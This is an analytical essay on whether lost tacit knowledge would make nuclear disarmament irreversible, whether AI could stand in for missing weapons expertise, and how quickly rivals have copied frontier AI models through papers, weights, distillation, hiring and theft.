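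Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for his work on conflict, thought a world like that would be very dangerous. In his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, he imagined a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to attack one another's nuclear plants first. Every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, because whoever finished the first few bombs could threaten or attack everyone else.

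Schell and Schelling both assumed that countries could rebuild quickly, but they differed over whether anyone could win a race to rearm. Suppose country A needs 6 months to build a bomb and country B needs 18, and that B notices A's work after 3 months and starts at once. A finishes in month 6 and B in month 21, so for 15 months A is the only nuclear power and B has no bomb to deter it. This supports Schelling's view that a country could win. Schell's plan works best when rivals can rebuild at about the same speed and would notice cheating almost immediately.

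If a longer halt doubled both building times, to 12 months and 36, A would finish in month 12 and B in month 39, giving A a monopoly of 27 months. The loss of skill would therefore give whoever got ahead a longer monopoly. But B and its allies would also have nine months instead of three between noticing the work and facing a bomb, and they could use that time for diplomacy, sanctions or an air strike. Whether the loss of skill makes disarmament safer therefore depends on how evenly countries lose it and how early they notice cheating. Countries would probably lose skill unevenly, because one with a large nuclear power industry would keep more relevant skills than one without.

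Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation envoy, criticised weaponless deterrence for a different reason. In a 2010 Hudson Institute paper, quoted at length in Foreign Policy In Focus, he warned that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. He noted that there are many levels of knowledge, and that understanding how a bomb works is very different from being able to build a compact warhead that can survive a flight through space on a missile. Some experts he interviewed thought that a workforce with no experience of building or testing the current American designs might barely be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably.

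This is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, but Ford used it to show that disarmed states could not count on rebuilding their deterrent. Foreign Policy In Focus draws the more hopeful conclusion that nuclear knowledge might get too rusty to be much use, which would make it less of an obstacle to disarmament.

Ford's experts were discussing the hardest case, the exact reproduction of sophisticated warheads. A government in a crisis would presumably build something easier. The Nth Country Experiment and the good record of first tests suggest that a capable state could do that without any veterans, provided it had the material. Schelling's race is also for the first few bombs, which need not be sophisticated. Ford therefore gives good reason to doubt that countries could quickly restore today's arsenals, but much less reason to think they couldn't threaten one another at all.

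Another problem with Schell's plan is that a country can't really rely on its ability to rebuild while letting that ability disappear. To keep the ability credible, each country would have to train new designers, maintain some factories and let people practise. American experience since 1992 suggests that this requires thousands of staff and a great deal of money. This work would keep the skills from fading and preserve the institutions with the most to gain from rearmament.

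### Taking apart the whole system

Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, wants to reduce the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons as far as possible. He treats a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system that falls apart unless people keep working to maintain it. The system consists of materials, skills, institutions and what he calls meanings, the shared beliefs that make nuclear weapons seem necessary or legitimate. If only the links between these elements break, they are fairly easy to reconnect, but rebuilding is much harder once the elements themselves have gone.

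Disarmament can be more or less irreversible. Ritchie starts from a scale proposed in 2011 by three researchers at VERTIC, a British organisation that studies how to verify treaties. It runs from taking bombs apart but keeping the components and everything else, to giving up every means of making new ones. He extends the scale to limits on civilian nuclear power, which is politically awkward because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology. He accepts that no point on the scale is completely secure, because a state that put rebuilding above everything else could probably manage it eventually. A realistic aim is to make rebuilding difficult enough, though there is no agreement on how difficult that is.

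His main example is the United States in the 1990s, which had no intention of disarming. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers saw fewer career prospects in them. By the end of the decade, critics were complaining that nobody in the Defense Department was clearly in charge of nuclear policy. Some accused the Clinton administration of "erosion by design". The government then took steps to stop the decline.

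The episode supports Ritchie's view that skill depends on careers, budgets and beliefs as well as on what individuals know. It gives less reason to think that a loss of skill would last, because the decline alarmed people who understood it and had the influence to reverse it. A disarming state would have to resist pressure from such people for decades, until few of them were left.

Ritchie thinks stigma would be the deepest kind of irreversibility, and compares nuclear weapons with slavery and chemical warfare. The chemical comparison is useful because many countries could make chemical weapons and nearly all have chosen not to. Yet Syria used them in its civil war, so stigma evidently does not restrain every government. Stigma would also find it harder to prevent nuclear armament, because a secret arsenal could be worth far more if no other country had one.

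### South Africa's dismantled arsenal

Ritchie admits that his analysis is speculative, since no established nuclear power has disarmed. South Africa comes closest, as the only state that has built its own nuclear arsenal and given it up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, and had since dismantled them.

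South Africa chose the simpler gun design and carried out no confirmed nuclear test. Its engineers had a device ready by about 1977, but the enrichment plant did not produce enough uranium for a bomb until 1979, so once again the wait for material makes it difficult to tell how hard the weapon itself was to make. The programme was also small. In *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994), the physicist David Albright put the weapons workforce at about 300 when the programme ended, with roughly half working directly on the bombs. MacKenzie and Spinardi observed that governments had made their first weapons more ambitious than necessary, and they named South Africa as a possible exception.

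The government treated the parts of the programme quite differently:

- It destroyed the weapons' components and shredded the design documents. It kept production records from the enrichment plant, which inspectors from the IAEA later used to check how much uranium the country had made.
- It melted down the uranium from the bombs and placed it under IAEA inspection, but did not give it up. South Africa later used some to make medical isotopes and resisted American requests to hand over the rest.
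- It closed the weapons workshops, and the staff moved to other jobs or lost theirs. Some of those laid off reportedly threatened to reveal secrets unless they received more severance pay.

The skills remained after the paperwork was gone. In 2004 South African police found equipment for Libya's planned enrichment plant at a local engineering firm, which had been making it for Khan's network. The firm's work was civilian-style engineering rather than weapons design, but it illustrates why MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about related industries.

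How fast South Africa could rebuild depends mostly on whether it could use its stored uranium. A capable team with that uranium might need only a year or two to reconstruct a simple gun-type weapon, although inspectors would probably notice the uranium leaving storage. Otherwise the country would first need a new enrichment plant, and the original took most of the 1970s to build and start up. These are rough guesses from the programme's history, and they also depend on how many veterans could still help, since anybody who was 35 in 1989 would be about 72 in 2026.

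In Ritchie's terms, South Africa dismantled the institutions and let the weapon-specific skills decay, but it kept the most important material. Its disarmament has nevertheless lasted more than thirty years. The best explanation is that its reasons for having the bomb disappeared. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Later governments made opposition to nuclear weapons part of South Africa's diplomacy. MacKenzie and Spinardi were therefore right to add motives to their argument. We can learn little from South Africa about whether lost skill would hold back a country that had changed its mind, because it hasn't tried to rebuild.

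### AI as a replacement for the missing people

MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that people could regain a lost skill only through practice or from someone who still had it. AI may now offer another route. Allison and Herzog suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that models trained on scientific papers, simulation data and manuals could guide inexperienced staff through work that once required specialists. In the worst case, they write, the leading systems might rival a whole design team within a few years.

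They disagree with Montgomery, who expected countries to have trouble absorbing new technologies. They reply that his examples were mostly machines, whereas people almost everywhere already use general-purpose AI. That makes AI easier to adopt, but a country that uses it well in offices might still struggle to use it in a plutonium laboratory. They also accept that physics and the supply of material would limit what even a superintelligent assistant could do.

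Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model of the race between states that hide weapons work and those that look for it. They define

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*),

where *P* is the ability to work on a bomb without being noticed, *D* is the ability to detect such work, and the difference is a "relative advantage index". They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. *P* grows along a smooth curve up to a ceiling, which represents the limits of physics and material. *D* rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. As the index rises, each secret attempt is more likely to escape notice, and above a certain level more states decide to try.

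The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| How fast technologies that help proliferators improve | With ordinary progress in detection | With large early investment in detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 3 years | 16% | Close to 0 |
| Doubling every 25 months | 30% | About 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 76% | About 59% |

Allison and Herzog do not offer these figures as forecasts. They chose the starting values and many of the other numbers because they seemed plausible. The model shows that early spending on detection achieves much more when the other side improves slowly. It cannot show whether AI replaces tacit knowledge, because it assumes that the ability to build a bomb in secret grows about as fast as AI does. If AI were very good at calculation but little help with the physical work of building a bomb, the fastest scenario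 would greatly exaggerate the danger.

### Trials with novices

Nobody is going to publish a trial in which novices make bomb parts with an AI assistant, so the best evidence comes from biology, where there is a similar debate. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It proposes breaking tacit knowledge down into smaller abilities, and argues that an AI model could give guidance in words for many of them. Its main case is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself to make a bomb, largely from online sources. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, he had to choose between methods and repeatedly solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions.

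His case shows that a determined person can acquire a surprising amount of practical skill alone, but not how often this happens, since people who tried and gave up rarely leave a record. RAND's definition also makes the barrier look easier to remove than it may be. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as somebody puts it into words, any good advice counts as reducing the tacit knowledge required, even if the person who receives it still can't do the work.

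Critics think advice helps but is not enough. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that a written protocol reflects the laboratory where it was written, and that users elsewhere have to adapt it to different water, equipment and local expertise. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a leading proponent of this view stresses organisation as well as tacit knowledge. She also says that biological programmes face difficulties that nuclear ones do not, so results from biology may not fully apply to the bomb.

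The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of practical tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The tasks stood in for a longer procedure that could be used to cause harm, and the trial mainly measured how many people completed the core sequence.

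Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps, though few of these differences were statistically clear. Hong and colleagues combined the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

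AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. A natural conclusion from the two studies is that AI supplies the explicit knowledge and the hands-on part is the remaining obstacle.

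*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this result. It reexamines the 2025 trial using participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task. Many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

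Bad advice from the models explains part of this failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. Their 41 per cent may be too high, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more capable to begin with. SecureBio and RAND, which carried out the reanalysis, are also among the organisations most worried about biological risk. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that the trial understated what a better model could do. The trial measured how much AI helped novices in mid-2025, and that result is out of date by the end of 2026.

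### Relearning weapons work with AI

How much AI could help with lost weapons skills depends on which skills are missing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one, running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Their estimates are for biology, but learning times in weapons work vary similarly, from Los Alamos's glovebox course to the five or ten years that designers said they needed to learn their work. Losing the quickly learned skills would hardly delay a rebuilding state, with or without AI. The delay would come mainly from having to develop judgement again and relearn skills, such as plutonium handling, that people can practise in very few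 places.

AI is improving at judgement too, but from a lower level. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 points when they had to decide what to do next. The best two agents met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The test is somewhat harsh, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an AI solved too easily, and because a laboratory's choice isn't always the only good one. The results still fit a report by Google and MIT that found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it at the bench, as described in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall,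 2026).

A team rebuilding a bomb in secret could probably use AI to plan and interpret small experiments, and to choose a design with large margins. But the team could not check the AI's answers about a complete device without a nuclear test, which would reveal the project.

The biggest change for disarmament may be in what survives in the archives. Los Alamos already uses Terrier to search its old documents, and people could still use a model trained on such records before a halt to answer questions after the last designer had died. The model would preserve mostly what Collins calls relational knowledge. A disarming state would have to delete such models along with the records, and inspectors could never be sure that no copy remained. They have a much better chance of tracking fissile material, because a state cannot copy it and needs large plants to make more.

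## How fast frontier AI has been copied, and by which routes

The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are files that people can copy, as is a model trained on a weapons archive. By most estimates, rivals in 2026 matched a new frontier model within three to eight months. It is harder to tell what they copied, or how much of the delay came from missing know-how, because most also had much less computing power than the leaders.

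### What there is to copy

A laboratory that wants to catch up could use five things that its rival has.

| What a rival might copy | What it consists of | What the rival could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Run that model and adapt it |
| Training code | Software | Repeat the same kind of training, given chips and data |
| Data | Text, and problems with answers a program can check | Train its own model |
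| Written methods | Papers and internal reports | Follow the recipe, as far as its authors wrote it down |
| Judgement | The experience of people who have run large trainings | Choose good experiments and notice when a training run is going wrong |

The first four are explicit knowledge, and judgement is mostly tacit. Weights are an odd kind of explicit knowledge because they contain the finished result but not how people produced it. A company that obtains them can run the model the same day if it has the chips, but it still doesn't know how to train a better one.

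### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the replication lag compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also roughly indicate the lag between China and the United States. The usual method is to combine many test scores into one scale, take an open-weight model's score, and find when a closed model first reached it.

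Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader was clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and simply compared scores. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), used its own tests, some of them not public. Two other estimates cover only cyber skills, such as breaking into computer networks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the other.

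| Comparison | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if they must score strictly higher | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models on cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
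| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM and was formerly called Zhipu AI) are all Chinese companies.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics contest, against 100 per cent for the best American model. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent against 78. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found lags of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests,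 intentionally or not, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how misleading a single test can be. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in 41 attempts to write an attack on browser software, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. On Raschka's index, which averages over many skills, K3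 was 95 days behind.

Published lags also don't include the time laboratories hold models before releasing them. If the leader had a working model for six months before release, the time between the first success and the copy is six months longer than the release dates suggest. Releases are irregular, too. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leading models, so the estimate depends on which one the analyst picks.

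The biggest difficulty is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It adds that a follower who understood a new model completely on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. A lag of four to eight months would then leave about one to five months for working out how the leader did it. This calculation is too simple, since followers start training before the leader's release and make many of the same discoveries independently. Still, it suggests that missing know-how delays a well-equipped follower by months, not years.

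Some people expect the lag to grow. Epoch AI quotes the head of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap may be widening, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a nine-month lag. Ahmed's reasons are export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, and do not include a shortage of skilled people.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

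Outsiders can most closely follow the copying of o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more training and more time to think. It also reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a hard American mathematics exam, compared with 12 per cent for its previous model.

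The announcement left out nearly everything a rival trying to copy the model would want, including the training algorithm, the data and how OpenAI scored the model's attempts. OpenAI also showed users only summaries of the model's raw chains of thought, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, which is close to what General Groves thought the world's physicists had learned from Hiroshima.

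Academics immediately tried to fill the gaps. In October, Qin and colleagues (2024) published *O1 Replication Journey*. They said they had too little information and too few resources to aim to match o1. They guessed that a model should learn from whole explorations of a problem, including wrong turns and corrections, and used a search program to generate such explorations. With only 327 examples, their model did over 8 per cent better on a set of mathematics problems than a conventionally trained one.

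In November the same project took what it called a shortcut. In *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2*, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompted o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, to fill in the reasoning that its summaries left out, then trained a model on the resulting long solutions. The trained model beat o1-preview, the first version OpenAI had released, on the AIME. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of these attempts, points out that o1-mini also beat o1-preview on that exam, so the new model had not overtaken the one whose solutions it was trained on.

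### What DeepSeek had to find out

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a method that was much simpler than many outsiders had expected. DeepSeek started with a large general model it had already built, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. The program gave each solution a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer, and the training compared that reward with the rewards of the whole group:

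*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right solutions more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. After 10,400 rounds of this, the experimental version of the model solved 77.9 per cent of AIME problems, up from 15.6 per cent, without having been shown worked examples of long reasoning. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek also reported that it had tried search programs and step-by-step grading, which outsiders had thought promising, without much success.

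DeepSeek therefore had to rediscover which approach would work, and the answer can be stated in a paragraph. Like the warning about the plutonium gun in the Soviet case, that answer would have saved other teams months of work on the wrong approach.

The paper also contains many smaller lessons of the kind people learn by training models. The setting that limits how far each round can change the model must be neither too low nor too high. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek had to make the model's choice of words less random to keep its writing coherent. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with more such steps the model might learn to exploit the scoring instead of improving. DeepSeek presumably learned each of these lessons by watching a run go wrong. In Collins's terms they are relational knowledge, because DeepSeek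 could explain each one in a sentence once it chose to.

It is unclear how much of R1 was copied. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it showed a preview of R1 only ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, so it may already have been well on the way to R1 by then. But the press had reported in November 2023 on a reasoning project at OpenAI. If that project was an early form of o1, OpenAI may have had its first success more than a year before R1.

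Epoch's index, a broader measure, shows a similar lag of a little over five months. The full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scored about 143, and an updated R1 scored about 142 in May 2025.

Computing power does not explain R1's success. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. But differences in computing power make it hard to compare DeepSeek with the academics. Like DeepSeek, Qin and colleagues lacked OpenAI's know-how, but they also had neither a base model like V3 nor the chips to train one. Even with DeepSeek's recipe in October 2024, they could probably have reproduced R1 only on a much smaller scale.

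### Papers and released weights

R1's release gave everyone a written recipe. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle, using less than $30 of computing. Willison (2025) quotes a passage saying that some Chinese laboratories "literally started" building large models after DeepSeek's success, and that many Chinese companies needed only about six months to come close to the best open-weight models. These companies had DeepSeek's papers and weights, but most had little or no direct contact with OpenAI. Their progress is therefore evidence against the view that copying requires working beside the originators. However, they could also hire from one another, and nobody has separated the effect of that hiring from the effect of the papers.

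Publication has also enabled copying in other parts of AI. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and code. Some of their methods have become standard across the industry. American laboratories also read Chinese laboratories' papers, so Epoch doubts that publication helps the followers much more than the leaders.

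Released weights let developers adapt a model without training one from scratch. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly by adjusting weights that Alibaba had already trained at great expense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. Weights are much less useful for learning how to train a successor. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or code, and within about a week the AI company Hugging Face had started a public project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

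SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* tracks open-weight models over a longer period. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of four tests. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on a later set, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. The developers who narrowed the gap also had far more chips than open-weight developers had in 2023, so shared knowledge was not the only cause.

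### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is the most disputed route because the leading laboratories forbid rivals to use their models this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month. It had made a similar accusation soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared.

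DeepSeek had already answered the earlier accusation in a later version of its R1 paper. It wrote that it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, because such text was common on the web by 2024, but it is also convenient for DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check it without the data. R1's training would be hard to explain as distillation, because the reward came from checking answers and OpenAI had hidden its models' chains of thought.

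Nobody doubts that the technique works. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and published them. Epoch AI gives their scores:

| Model | Active size (billions of parameters) | AIME | Graduate-level science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 itself | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

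Epoch estimates that this takes around 4 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thought that this much could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. Epoch guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation lets a laboratory reach similar all-round ability with several times less computing power, but it doubts that the saving reaches tenfold.

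This makes distillation partly a substitute for chips. A rival's model gains some of the original's abilities, but the rival learns little about why the original turned out well, so a rival that catches up this way has not necessarily learned how the leader trains models. Lambert also points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings, so its developers must build the practice tasks and run the training themselves.

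Distillation might also explain why followers do well at some tasks and poorly at others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation for K3's poor results in writing cyberattacks. American models usually refuse to write cyberattacks for ordinary customers, so their outputs would contain few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have had too little computing power to train K3 thoroughly on such long tasks, or may have cared more about websites.

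### Staff moves

If judgement is scarce, the quickest way to get it should be to hire people who have it. Researchers often move between American laboratories, and the leading laboratories pay heavily for them. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High pay is only weak evidence of rare tacit knowledge, because it could also reward talent or reflect how much money a company will lose if expensive chips stand idle.

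Epoch reports that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so movement between countries does not simply bring American skill to China. But Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, mostly in the past year, according to The Next Web (2026).

DeepSeek relied largely on people trained in China. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked outside the country. Nearly a quarter had some American experience. This is good evidence that a laboratory does not need many veterans of the leading American companies, though it doesn't rule out that a few were influential.

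People tend to move to laboratories with a lot of computing power because they can do the most interesting work there. A laboratory that improves after hiring veterans has often bought chips in the same year, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new staff or the chips contributed more.

### Theft, leaks and lawsuits

The clearest criminal case concerns explicit knowledge. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Neither company became known for a leading model, but this is weak evidence that the documents were useless without the people who wrote them. Ding was arrested before he could do much with them, and many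 described systems built around Google's own chips, which a start-up could not have made.

Other cases are only accusations. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, alleging that departing staff had taken secrets about its Grok models. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Such lawsuits rarely establish how useful a secret was to the other side, and courts cannot order employees who change companies to give back their skills.

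Weights have leaked too. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later somebody posted them on the internet. Within weeks hobbyists were running the model on laptops without help from Meta's engineers, as one would expect if weights are the most explicit of the five things a rival might copy. The leak did not give the hobbyists the means to train Llama's successor, which required thousands of chips as well as skill.

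### Signs of tacit knowledge in training

The record of a training run can reveal skills that papers leave out. In 2022 Meta published an unusually frank one for OPT-175B, its attempt to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. The run used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and staff took more than 100 machines out of service. Several times the model's error shot up instead of falling. The engineers learned to return to an earlier saved version and continue with smaller adjustments, and they tried several other remedies during the run.

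These logs record judgement calls, such as deciding in the middle of the night whether a bad reading would correct itself. Much of that judgement can be written down, and a newcomer who reads the logbook learns what the trouble looks like and what fixed it. The newcomer still lacks practice, which is hard to get without a large number of chips, because many of these failures appear only when thousands of machines run together. Skill in large training runs and access to computing power therefore tend to be found together, and a laboratory that lacks both could blame poor results on both.

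Followers' spending also hints that the published recipes are incomplete. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They could presumably skip many of these experiments if the recipes were complete. But some of the work must be original research, and some would be necessary anyway because a recipe for one model rarely suits another exactly.

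Researchers themselves emphasise resources and organisation more than secret tricks. One commentator who had spoken to most of the leading Chinese laboratories described them as "heavily resource limited", in a passage carried by the podcast PodRocket. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people. Knowing how to organise people is collective knowledge in Collins's sense. Liang had reason to stress it because DeepSeek could boast about its own organisation, and a laboratory short of chips has equally good reason to blame the shortage.

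### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are a better test than the Chinese companies because neither was short of computing power. According to Epoch figures cited by PodRocket, Meta had about 11 per cent of the computing power available to AI laboratories, the same as OpenAI and nearly twice Anthropic's 6 per cent. But Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, so its language-model researchers had a smaller share.

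Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024, by Raschka's measure. Meta then fell further behind. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company reportedly discussed abandoning its largest version, Behemoth. By May 2025, according to Business Insider, 11 of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left, several of them for the French company Mistral, which two of them had helped to found. A loss of tacit knowledge could explain Meta's decline, but so could other causes such as poor management, and Meta still had many experienced people, including those who had made Llama 3.1.

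In the summer of 2025 Meta spent enormous sums hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including some who had worked on o1. Epoch was still waiting for the results when it published its essay on 7 April 2026. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch's index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that level two months earlier.

The timing suggests that the veterans helped. But at the same time, Meta also reorganised its laboratories, bought nearly half of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and kept building data centres. By then R1's recipe had also been public for over a year. Meta would probably have improved without the hires, though perhaps not as much.

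Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a small team that included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and bought a huge number of chips. Two years later, its Grok 4 scored 147, about the same as OpenAI's o3, released twelve weeks earlier. This is the fastest example of what experienced researchers and money can do together, but because xAI had both, it doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

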